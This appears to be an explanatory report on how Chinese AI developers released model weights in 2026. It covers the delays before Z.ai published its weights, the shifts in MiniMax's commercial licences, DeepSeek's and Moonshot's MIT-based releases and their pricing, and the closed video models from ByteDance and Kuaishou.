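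The loss is smaller when the new model is an upgrade of one that people already have. GLM-5.1 was GLM-5 with further post-training, and GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2. During those waits, a well-equipped team could download the older model and train it further on its own data. The team lacked only the results of Z.ai's latest round of training, but these were considerable. Z.ai measured a gain of about 50% from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on its own programming test.

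### How long the delays lasted

In 2026, Z.ai was one of several Chinese developers that sold access to a model before releasing its weights. The table counts from the day a developer launched or announced the model under its own name, so it leaves out Pony Alpha.

| Model | Developer | Hosted launch | Weights published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 11 February | 11 February | 0 |
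| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | March | About 11 April | 11 or more |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 27 March | 7 April | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 16 June | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July | 27 July | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August | 12 or 13 August | 9 or 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | 25 or 28 August | 11 or 14 |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | 23 November | No reported release by 2 December | 9 or more |

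When Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April, the newest models from Z.ai and MiniMax were also available only as services. Nine days later, the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and MiniMax's M2.7 were both out, while Qwen3.6-Plus stayed closed. The only sign of this difference on 2 April was that Z.ai had promised to release the weights of the model it was selling, while Alibaba had promised those of smaller models.

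When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said that the weights would be available "soon in two weeks", which meant about 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, says they arrived three days early, on 25 August. The article relies on a check of Hugging Face on 2 September, so its date may be when Z.ai created the page for the weights, before opening it to the public. SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai had created the page for GLM-5.1 on 3 April, four days before that model's release. The launch date of GLM-5.3 is also uncertain, because Z.ai's release notes list it under 18 August. The shortest delay these dates allow is a week, from 18 to 25 August.

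Z.ai also attached a new licence to GLM-5.3, close to MIT but with an extra condition for very large hosting companies. It used the plain MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters that it released at almost the same time. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. Most of these downloads were therefore of a model released under a standard licence with little or no delay, though download counts don't show how many people used the models seriously.

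Where both dates are known, the completed delays at three companies lasted about ten days to two weeks. That looks like the start of a convention, although the sample is small. Z.ai's own delays show no steady trend, going from none to 11 days, back to none, and then to about two weeks.

### When a delay becomes closure

The 11-day wait for GLM-5.1's weights was short compared with the 81 days it spent as Z.ai's newest model, before GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3 that period is 101 days, and Z.ai withheld the weights for 11% to 14% of it. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.8-Max for less than 10% of its 105 days as the company's newest model. Given these short delays, it makes little sense to call any of the three a closed model.

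Old weights remain useful after a successor arrives. According to its page *GLM-5.1*, the hosting company Doubleword kept selling access to the model until 30 October, more than six months after Z.ai published the weights. Two newer flagships had come out by then.

But if a developer publishes each flagship only after the next one is on sale, its best model, the one customers most want, is always closed, even though the developer can truthfully say that it opens everything it makes. For flagships at least, it is sensible to count a delay as closure when it lasts until the next model is on sale. By this standard, a two-week wait can be trivial for a model that is replaced after three months and serious for one that is replaced after three weeks.

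GLM-5.4 may stay closed. Z.ai opened it to Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November. *GLM-5.4* (2026), by Willison, a programmer who tests new models on a widely read blog, quotes the company's plan to release the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening", but Z.ai gave no date. Willison had to buy a subscription to try the model because Z.ai hadn't yet put it on its regular API. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) that API access would follow a safety assessment.

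The next day, *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, described the model as having closed weights. This was correct, but it would also have been correct of GLM-5.1 on 28 March. On 2 December Z.ai opened the regular API at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), a short Chinese news item that doesn't mention the weights. GLM-5.4 was therefore available first to subscribers and nine days later to everyone with an API account.

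GLM-5.4 may not be Z.ai's newest model for long. Yicai reported that Z.ai had already announced that a much larger model was coming soon. Investors expected this to be GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, and to arrive in December, according to *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. If GLM-5.5 launches a month after GLM-5.4, a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.4's weights would last almost half its time as the newest model. If the weights come out after GLM-5.5 launches, GLM-5.4 will have been a closed flagship in practice, whatever Z.ai intended.

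Z.ai's record suggests that it will publish the weights. It kept its undated promise about GLM-5.1 within 11 days and met its deadline for GLM-5.3. If this wait is as long as the longest so far, it will end on 7 December.

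## MiniMax: weights to download, commercial use by permission

On 11 April 2026 MiniMax published the weights of M2.7, its newest language model, for anyone to download. The licence bars businesses from using them, for example to build a product, without MiniMax's written permission.

Some programmers doubt that the ban would hold up in court, because copyright protects human creative work and a computer produces weights automatically. They may be right, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit.

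In practice, the licence pushed companies towards MiniMax's paid API, which charged $0.30 per million input tokens for M2.7. A firm that wanted to run the weights itself commercially had to email MiniMax for permission, and the licence listed no price.

### Licences from M1 to M2.5

MiniMax's terms loosened in 2025 and then tightened in steps. The main releases were:

| Model | Weights published | Licence | What a business has to do |
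|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01 | January 2025 | MiniMax's own | Display a credit, and ask permission if it has over 100 million monthly users |
| M1 | June 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the usual notices |
| M2 | October 2025 | MIT, then modified MIT | Display the model's name if the business is very large |
| M2.5 | February 2026 | Modified MIT | Display the model's name |
| M2.7 | April 2026 | Non-commercial | Ask permission and display a credit |
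| M3 | June 2026 | MiniMax Community License | Display a credit and notify MiniMax, and ask permission above a stated revenue |

MiniMax's licence for Text-01 also forbade using the model's output to improve another large language model. That affects ordinary developers, who often train small models on the answers of big ones. M1 dropped all of these conditions. Laurent (2026) compared licence files in *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* and found that M1 carried a plain Apache 2.0 licence.

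MiniMax changed the license label on M2 twice. Its *update README*, an edit to the model's page from around launch, switched the label from Apache 2.0 to MIT, which made little difference to users. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, accordingly described M2 as free for commercial use under MIT. Then, sometime before late November 2025, rogeryoungh's *Update LICENSE* changed the label to "modified-mit". The modification, as Laurent quotes it, requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $30 million in annual recurring revenue to display "MiniMax M2" in their product.

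Very few companies are that big, and those that are need only show a name. Some users were still angry about how MiniMax changed the licence. In the Hugging Face post *YES!!*, CyborgPaloma had called the release under the MIT licence a "MASSIVE victory", but later added that MiniMax had switched licences "after the fact without saying anything" and that most serious free-software people would no longer call the model open source.

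Descriptions of M2.5's licence differ. The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* called it MIT. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* called it modified MIT and described the model as ready for commercial use. According to AI Tools Aggregator's *MiniMax-M2.5 Released* (2026), a weak source, the modification required commercial users to display "MiniMax M2.5", apparently regardless of their size. MiniMax also put a longer document in the model's repository. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5*, an entry in a public database of software licences, preserves the text. The document prohibits a list of uses, including military ones, and sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore.

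It isn't clear which document governed the weights, but under either one a business could use M2.5 without asking permission. M2.5 was still MiniMax's newest downloadable model at the beginning of April.

### The M2.7 licence, clause by clause

MiniMax launched M2.7 on 18 March as a service only. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) called it the company's first proprietary model and said businesses couldn't download it or run it themselves. About a week after the article came out, MiniMax released the weights on Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* dates that release to 11 April.

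The licence that came with the weights, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, starts from the wording of the MIT licence and changes it in the places that matter. MIT lets people deal in the software "without restriction", and M2.7's licence lets them do so "for non-commercial purposes". MIT includes the right to sell copies, while M2.7's licence has "provide copies" instead. The numbered clauses then set out the conditions:

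1. Anyone who passes on the model must include the copyright notice and the permission notice.
2. Anyone who uses it commercially must prominently display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or product documentation.
3. Nobody may use it commercially without MiniMax's prior written authorisation.
4. Commercial use means any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The examples include selling products or services that rely on the model, using an API to the model to support a business, and deploying a fine-tuned version for any commercial purpose.
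5. Personal use is free, including running the model on one's own machine to write code or develop applications. Non-profit organisations, universities and researchers can use it free for non-commercial research or teaching. People may modify the model for these purposes.

An appendix lists five prohibited uses, which apply to hobbyists as well as companies. Users may not generate illegal content, support "any military purpose", harm minors, spread false information with intent to cause harm, or promote discrimination. The M2.5 document listed nine prohibited uses.

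Clauses 2 and 3 apply together, so a company that gets permission still has to display the credit unless MiniMax waives it. Clause 4 applies to many companies besides those that host the model for others. For example, an accountancy firm that ran M2.7 in its own office to draft letters to clients would probably need permission, even though only its own staff would use the model.

M2.7's licence is largely meant to restrict business use, so the model is not open source by the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative maintains that definition, and one of the criteria Laurent quotes from it is that a licence may not restrict a program "from being used in a business".

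A business could easily have missed the change. NVIDIA's page described M2.7 as ready for commercial use and still gave the licence as modified MIT. NVIDIA may have had its own agreement with MiniMax, but that wouldn't protect a reader who downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. In September, Laurent's table of licences still listed MiniMax as allowing commercial use, based on M1 and M2.

### Signs of a late change

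MiniMax seems to have replaced milder terms with these shortly before the release. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* preserves a licence from an earlier version of the M2.7 repository. It is the MIT licence plus a requirement that commercial products display the name "MiniMax M2.7". The database classes it as permissive.

That file was called LICENSE-CODE, so it may have covered only the program files. But in a Hugging Face thread about the licence, one user linked to a version from "6 hours before public release" and called it much more reasonable, and another identified the linked file as LICENSE-MODEL. M2.5's repository has a file with that name, which allows commercial use. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user in the thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)* also noticed from the edit history that MiniMax had swapped the licence just before publishing.

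This is decent evidence that the repository changed, but weaker evidence of when MiniMax decided to change it. The company may have copied M2.5's files as a template, intending to replace them. But someone had already put M2.7's name into the old text, which counts against that explanation. A last-minute decision would also fit MiniMax's later account of arguments inside the company.

### The users' complaints and MiniMax's explanation

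On M2.7's Hugging Face page, a user accused MiniMax of lying when it called the model open source. The thread drew 56 comments, more than twice as many as any other listed there. A thread of thanks for the release got 11.

People in the angry thread mostly objected to the label. One wrote on Hugging Face, "If I need a lawyer to ship a product, it’s not open source." Others replied that MiniMax had released a model worth millions for free research, and that nobody was worse off for having it. Both sides have a point, and the two points are compatible. A free model for hobbyists is better than no model, but it is misleading to put "MIT" on a licence that bans commercial use.

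Ryan Lee, who runs developer relations at MiniMax, replied in the licence thread that the company was trying to balance open-source values with "business sustainability". Lee conceded that "modified MIT" had been a poor choice of words and said that MiniMax had already changed it. Lee added that businesses wouldn't necessarily have to pay but should get in touch.

A commenter in the same thread quoted a fuller explanation, apparently from Lee's post on X, that other companies were hosting MiniMax's models badly. They compressed the weights too much, set them up wrongly, or quietly substituted something else. Customers who tried these services thought MiniMax's models were mediocre and left.

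This is a real problem, and Z.ai's GLM-5 also performed quite differently from one host to another. But the problem doesn't explain the licence very well. Several commenters pointed out that MiniMax could have let anybody use the weights but allowed only hosts that met a quality standard to advertise "MiniMax". That would have dealt with bad hosts without restricting the accountancy firm.

Money better explains the breadth of the licence. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post on the Chinese technology blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that large cloud companies had begun selling cheap programming subscriptions based on other developers' open models, undercutting those developers' own APIs. MiniMax had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and was making heavy losses, so it could hardly ignore this. Requiring permission lets it charge companies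 that host its models or turn them away. The blog reports that Ollama obtained a commercial licence before offering M2.7 on its cloud service.

Lee also wrote that there had been "real internal disagreement over whether this project should be open-sourced at all", and that this licence was the best outcome Lee could get. Lee's argument was that if users responded to an imperfect release with mass backlash, colleagues who had opposed it would use that as an argument against the next one. This is unusually frank for a company representative speaking in public, but it is also a convenient answer to complaints, and outsiders can't check it. If it's true, the realistic alternative to a non-commercial M2.7 may have been a closed one.

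### A programmer with a paying client

The licence thread began with a practical question. Does someone who downloads M2.7 and uses it to code a commercial application need MiniMax's permission?

Suppose a freelance programmer runs M2.7 on a home computer, uses it to write a booking system, and charges a dentist $5,000 for the work. The finished system doesn't contain M2.7 or send it requests, so the dentist could keep using it without the model.

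The licence that users quoted at the start of the thread had only clauses 1 to 4, and the programmer's use of the model would probably have breached them. Its purpose was to earn $5,000, which is surely "monetary compensation". Old Zhang's AI Learning also concluded that, read literally, the terms stopped developers from using a self-hosted copy to write code for a commercial application.

Lee then said self-hosted use for coding was "absolutely allowed and free". MiniMax added clause 5, which permits "personal use, including self-hosted deployment for coding", along with developing applications, agents and tools.

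The licence doesn't make clear whether a freelancer's paid work for a dentist counts as personal use. Clause 5 ends its list with "other personal purposes", which suggests that everything on the list must be personal, and it doesn't override the ban in clause 3. But the licence already allowed all non-commercial use before MiniMax added clause 5. If the clause covers only unpaid coding, it added nothing and didn't settle the question people were asking. This second argument seems stronger, particularly alongside Lee's statement, so the freelancer is probably safe. The wording still leaves some doubt, and one commenter wrote that they might switch to another model "just to be sure".

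Small changes to the case make the answer clearer:

- If the booking system sends patients' messages to M2.7 to answer, the freelancer is selling a product that relies on the model and needs permission.
- If a company with ten programmers runs M2.7 on an office server, it is hard to call that personal use, so the company should ask.
- If the freelancer fine-tunes M2.7 on the dentist's old code first, the risk goes up, because clause 4 specifically mentions modified versions.

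Some commenters argued that the licence's restrictions also apply to any code the model writes. Their example was a volunteer who uses M2.7 to fix a bug in Linux, the free operating system. Google and Amazon run Linux on their servers, so the fix ends up in commercial use. This seems to read too much into the licence. The volunteer's purpose isn't commercial, and the licence restricts use of the model and works derived from it without mentioning its output. Text-01's licence did mention output, so MiniMax knew how to restrict it. Still, MiniMax could easily have added a sentence excluding output. Laurent notes that the French developer Mistral has one in its non-production licence.

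MiniMax's new terms apply only to M2.7, so a business that wants to avoid them can stay on M2.5. CIW notes that M2.5 scored higher than M2.7 on at least one programming test.

### How accurate the 2 April description was

On 2 April, Bloomberg cited MiniMax as a company that typically opened its models. The M2.7 licence came out nine days later, so it can't show that the report was wrong.

MiniMax had reversed course before, however. It changed M2's licence in autumn 2025, but so mildly that the change hardly affects the description. M2.7 counts more strongly against it, because by 2 April MiniMax had been selling the model for 15 days without publishing the weights.

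The description fairly summarized MiniMax's past practice. The company had published the weights of Text-01, M1, M2 and M2.5, and starting with M1 it had let businesses use them without asking permission. But the description was out of date by that week. CIW, writing at about the same time, made the opposite mistake and treated a gap of a few weeks as a change of strategy. MiniMax then released the weights but withheld the commercial rights, which neither account had prepared readers for.

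### M3 and the position in late 2026

MiniMax relaxed its terms with its next model, M3. SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* dates the launch to 1 June and the creation of the model's Hugging Face page to 2 June. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, businesses can use M3 commercially if they credit MiniMax and notify it, and they need prior authorisation only if their product brings in more than $20 million a year.

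One commenter in the April argument had predicted something like this, noting that Google had moved its Gemma models from an unpopular custom licence to Apache 2.0. MiniMax didn't go nearly that far, but its new terms pleased at least one user, who asked Lee on Hugging Face to apply M3's "great license" to M2.7 so that they could use the older model at work.

In July Lee said that MiniMax would keep publishing the weights of its most capable models. M3 makes this more believable than it would have been in April. But Lee had argued for open releases against colleagues, who may not have changed their minds. His promise also leaves MiniMax free to choose the licence, and M2.7 shows how much the licence can matter.

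MiniMax sells licences for commercial use of its models. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*, a help page from September, offers them for several video, audio and music models, including the H3 video model. There is no public price list. Companies can pay a fixed monthly fee or negotiate an annual deal. Those with less than $20 million in yearly revenue don't have to pay for the Music 3 model.

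By late 2026, most businesses could again download and use MiniMax's main language model, M3. The strictest terms still applied to an older model, M2.7. A start-up with $2 million in revenue can build a product on M3 after notifying MiniMax, but it has to write to the company and wait for permission before using M2.7.

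## DeepSeek and Moonshot: flagship weights published in April 2026

In April 2026, the same month MiniMax told businesses to ask permission before using its model, Moonshot and DeepSeek published their best models with hardly any conditions. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the day Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as a closed model. DeepSeek released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash on 24 April, both under the unmodified MIT licence. Both companies put the weights online on launch day.

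Alibaba had a stake in both approaches. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, described it in 2025 as a lead investor in Moonshot.

### The three models

DeepSeek (2026) gave its models' sizes in its launch announcement. Moonshot's figures appear in *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

| | Kimi K2.6 | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
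| Parameters | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters used at each step | 32 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Accepts | Text, images, video | Text | Text |
| Longest input | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Licence | Modified MIT | MIT | MIT |

V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model available at the time, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the company stores most of the weights at half a byte each. That should make the file a little over 800 gigabytes. Moonshot also uses a half-byte format, which puts Kimi K2.6 at 500 gigabytes or more. Either model needs a powerful server. V4-Flash, at around 150 gigabytes, is the realistic choice for a smaller organisation. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash reasons nearly as well as V4-Pro but knows fewer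 facts and does worse on difficult agent tasks.

DeepSeek had also made its model much more efficient at processing long inputs. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory to keep track of the text. Because the weights are public, competitors that host the model get the same efficiency gains.

Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, according to Index.vn's *DeepSeek V4 launches at one-eighth the price of GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, launched a day before V4-Pro, cost $30 per million output tokens.

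### How they ranked

Kimi K2.6 led the open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 54 points, and V4-Pro scored 52. GPT-5.5 scored 60, and the best models from Anthropic and Google also scored higher than Kimi. Alibaba's new closed model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, scored 52. (The newsletter article mistakenly counts it as open.) Anyone with the hardware could therefore download a model that scored at least as high as Alibaba's closed model.

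These scores shouldn't be compared with later ones. By June, GPT-5.5's score had dropped to 55, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests or how it combined them.

Kimi did less well on Code Arena, where people compare web pages made by two models without knowing which made which. On 26 April it ranked sixth of 67, just behind Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which was also free to download. Claude Opus 4.7 was 36 points ahead of Kimi. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Claude's page about 55% of the time, which is a small difference for most customers.

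DeepSeek announced V4-Pro with a claim of performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". In the technical report, however, it placed the model's reasoning slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that the company was about three to six months behind the frontier. The report's description is more believable, since a company has little reason to understate its own model's performance. DeepSeek also reported that V4-Pro was about level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public tests of agents.

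### What the MIT licence lets people do

In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) applies the MIT licence to both the weights and the code. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the work, provided they include the copyright notice and the licence text with any copies they pass on. The work comes without a warranty.

A hosting company can download V4-Pro and start selling access the same day without contacting or paying DeepSeek, and it can charge less than DeepSeek does. It doesn't have to show its customers the notice, because they never receive a copy of the weights. It can also compress the model to save money, even if the answers get worse. MiniMax complained about this kind of hosting, and DeepSeek gave up the right to prevent it. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that V4 launched with "full support" from Huawei's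 chips, which gave Chinese hosts that struggle to buy American chips another reason to be interested.

A bank can install V4-Pro on its own machines, train it further on loan records and keep the result secret, since the MIT license doesn't require anyone to share their changes. If the model makes an expensive mistake, the bank will have a hard time recovering the loss from DeepSeek, but it can decide for itself when to upgrade. DeepSeek makes that decision for its API customers. When V4 came out, the company redirected two older model names to V4-Flash and announced that the old names would stop working on 24 July. A bank running the older weights itself could have kept using them.

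A researcher can examine the model's internals, alter them and publish the altered version. The MIT license also has no clause against training another model on V4's answers, whereas MiniMax had forbidden such training on Text-01's answers.

In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) of Interconnects in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. A federal contractor therefore can't rely on DeepSeek's licence alone. Brand and Lambert added that it wasn't clear how the order would apply to other companies' models that build on DeepSeek's.

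### Moonshot's extra condition

Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2.6. A commercial product has to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The revenue threshold is equivalent to $240 million a year, eight times the threshold in a similar clause of MiniMax's licence for M2.

The researcher wouldn't notice the difference, and neither would the bank, as long as it used Kimi only for internal work. If the bank put Kimi in an app with 120 million customers, it would have to credit the model on screen. A giant cloud company would have to as well, but customers usually pick a hosted model by name, so the credit would matter little to it. The condition mainly affects large companies that would like users to think they built the model themselves.

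Moonshot's licence for its next big model, Kimi K3, is stricter. It requires companies that run or fine-tune the model for others to sign a commercial agreement (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*).

### What DeepSeek doesn't publish

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, but it hasn't released that text. The model card lists the sources only as public information on the internet and datasets licensed from other companies, without naming any websites or suppliers. For later training, DeepSeek's researchers wrote or generated questions and answers, a small portion of which may have been based on what users had typed.

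DeepSeek is much more open than Moonshot about its methods. Its technical report is more than 50 pages long and describes, for example, how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Competitors can copy this method. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how Kimi K2.6's training differed from the previous version's, so it gave competitors a strong model but less help in building their own.

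### How DeepSeek could afford it

DeepSeek didn't need customers in its first few years. Its parent company, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund High-Flyer, had once been worth $8 billion and paid for everything, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Interconnects observed in 2025 that DeepSeek hadn't put much into its chatbot or its API. Minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, leaked that July, suggest that it had even considered shutting down its consumer products. Alibaba had more to lose by giving models away because it had a cloud business.

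DeepSeek began taking outside money after V4 came out. It closed its first round in June, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang personally put in around 20 billion yuan of that and so kept control of the company. In October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put the next round at 80 billion yuan or more. (Tencent is a Chinese internet group and CATL makes batteries.) Other reports put it as high as $15 billion, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

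These rounds came too late to have paid for the April release. They make it easier for DeepSeek to keep publishing models, but they also bring in shareholders who may eventually want it to stop.

DeepSeek does earn some revenue, and in the leaked minutes Liang called business customers its largest source. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that companies running the models themselves pay DeepSeek nothing, so these customers must be buying API access. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of part of the leaked material, reports that Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026. Liang said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling API access, which would be enough to support a listed company.

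On 13 August DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro and raised its prices by as much as 1,100%, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). The 1,100% increase applies to cached input, which is text the server has recently processed and can reuse. Its price went from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 at peak times. Output rose to 27 yuan, or about $4, roughly 15% more than the launch price in April, though DeepSeek may have offered discounts in between. In its notice, DeepSeek (2026) set off-peak prices at half the peak rate.

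Anyone who disliked the new prices could use the same model through another host. DeepSeek must have expected enough customers to stay, or had so little spare computing power that it didn't mind losing a few.

### The reasons Liang gave

Liang explained the policy most fully in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, since competitors catch up anyway, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to invent things. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that publishing helped it recruit because researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He also wanted other companies to make products from DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually follow OpenAI and close its models, he answered, "We will not change to closed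 source."

The claim that publishing costs nothing was easier to believe in 2024, when a hedge fund was funding DeepSeek. Once API sales are the main source of revenue, DeepSeek loses income whenever a customer goes to a cheaper host. In the same interview, Liang said the company had no short-term plans to raise money. Less than two years later it was doing so, though it has so far kept its promise about openness.

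By 2026 the promise sounded a little weaker. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and that this was compatible with making money. That account relies on the leaked transcript, which Bloomberg hadn't been able to verify. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, also reported that Liang had pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open models, so the gist of the account is probably right.

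The transcript is less reliable about DeepSeek's finances. Liang says in it that the government "won't give me a single cent", but Fan and Li list a state-backed AI investment fund among the first-round investors. Liang may have meant only that nobody would rescue the company if it failed.

### DeepSeek's licences before and after V4

DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1, with a custom licence for the weights, then switched to the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025. Brand and Lambert credit that change with leading many other Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 that year. Moonshot had moved further toward openness, since its first models, K1 and K1.5, were closed and it began publishing weights only after R1.

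DeepSeek has mostly kept using the MIT licence since then. ChinaTalk wrote in summer 2026 that DeepSeek had released every model since R1 under that licence, and SemiAnalysis lists it for both the April preview of V4-Pro and the official version in August. In October, Brand and Lambert included a newer model, V4.1-Flash, in their roundup of open releases.

DeepSeek announced in December that offering a model as a service and publishing its weights would need separate approvals, while still describing itself as committed to open weights. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek releases weights "primarily" under the MIT licence, which leaves room for a stricter licence on a future model.

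## ByteDance and Kuaishou: video models kept proprietary

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, both released in February 2026, are proprietary video models, as were all their earlier versions. In April, a ChinaTalk article arguing that Chinese AI companies were going closed source listed them alongside closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai. The two video models show that a Chinese company can build a business on closed models, but they aren't evidence of a change in course, because neither company had opened its earlier versions.

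Neither company advertises that its video models are closed. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), dated 12 February, presents the model as the successor to Seedance 1.5 and describes its abilities at length without mentioning weights or a licence. Kuaishou, which has sold Kling as a service since 2024, took the same approach in its results for the third quarter of 2025, which introduced Kling 2.5 Turbo as an upgrade for people who make videos. When Alibaba held back Qwen3.6-Plus, it promised developers some smaller models. ByteDance and Kuaishou had no need to make a similar promise, because they had no users waiting for a download.

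Both companies publish other kinds of model. ByteDance released Seed-OSS-36B, a medium-sized language model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and Kuaishou released KAT-Dev-32B, a programming model, the next month. But ByteDance does not publish its best language models. According to its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, people use them through the Doubao app, a programming tool called TRAE and an API.

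### How ByteDance sells Seedance

Seedance 2.0 turns a written description into a video clip with sound, up to 15 seconds long. Users can also supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references, for example to keep a character's face the same from one shot to the next. The model ranked in the top two on the video leaderboards of Arena and Artificial Analysis that spring, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. ByteDance hasn't disclosed the model's size, design or training data.

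At launch, Seedance 2.0 was available on the Dreamina website, Doubao, and the developer platform of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.0*. In March ByteDance brought the model to users abroad through CapCut, its video-editing app, where it is part of the paid tier. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) dates full API access for businesses to 14 April, which was 61 days after the launch post. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot each published their delayed weights in less time than that.

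ByteDance also lets other companies resell the model. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found Seedance 2.0 on one reseller, Higgsfield, at $0.30 per second of video. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing*, checked on 28 August, compares the newer Seedance 2.5 with Alibaba's Wan 3.0. Pika's *Seedance 2.5* gives a price per million tokens and a formula for counting them from the video's resolution, frame rate and length. At 24 frames per second, each second of 720p video uses 21,600 tokens and costs about $0.24.

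| Model | Resolution | Price per second | Price of 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 720p | $0.30 | $4.50 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 720p | $0.24 | $3.60 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 720p | About $0.24 | About $3.64 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 480p | $0.103 | $1.55 |
| Wan 3.0 | 480p | $0.05 | $0.75 |

These prices are high compared with text. One 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 costs as much as sending about 15 million tokens to Qwen3.6-Plus.

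Many customers pay them anyway. According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance targets July launch of upgraded AI video model* (2026), Seedance 2.0 quickly became the main tool of China's micro-drama industry, which makes serials with very short episodes for phones. At Higgsfield's price, two minutes of footage would cost $36 if every clip were usable and $180 if producers threw away four clips out of five, still far less than hiring actors and a crew. Volcano Engine claims that film and drama producers cut their costs by 70% to 90%. The figure is the seller's own, but a large saving is plausible.

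ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, a few weeks later than planned. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) reported that the model makes 30-second clips and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips. ByteDance again started with its own apps. Its *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* directs users to Jimeng, the Chinese counterpart of Dreamina, and to the Pro version of Doubao, and says API access is coming soon.

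### Kling's revenue and planned stock listing

Kuaishou is a listed company and reports some figures for Kling, whereas ByteDance is private. According to the research firm Sacra, Kling earns money from monthly subscriptions, credits spent on each clip, and businesses that sign contracts or use the API. Kling has more than 60 million registered users, and Sacra puts average revenue at about $4 a year per user, so most of them presumably pay nothing.

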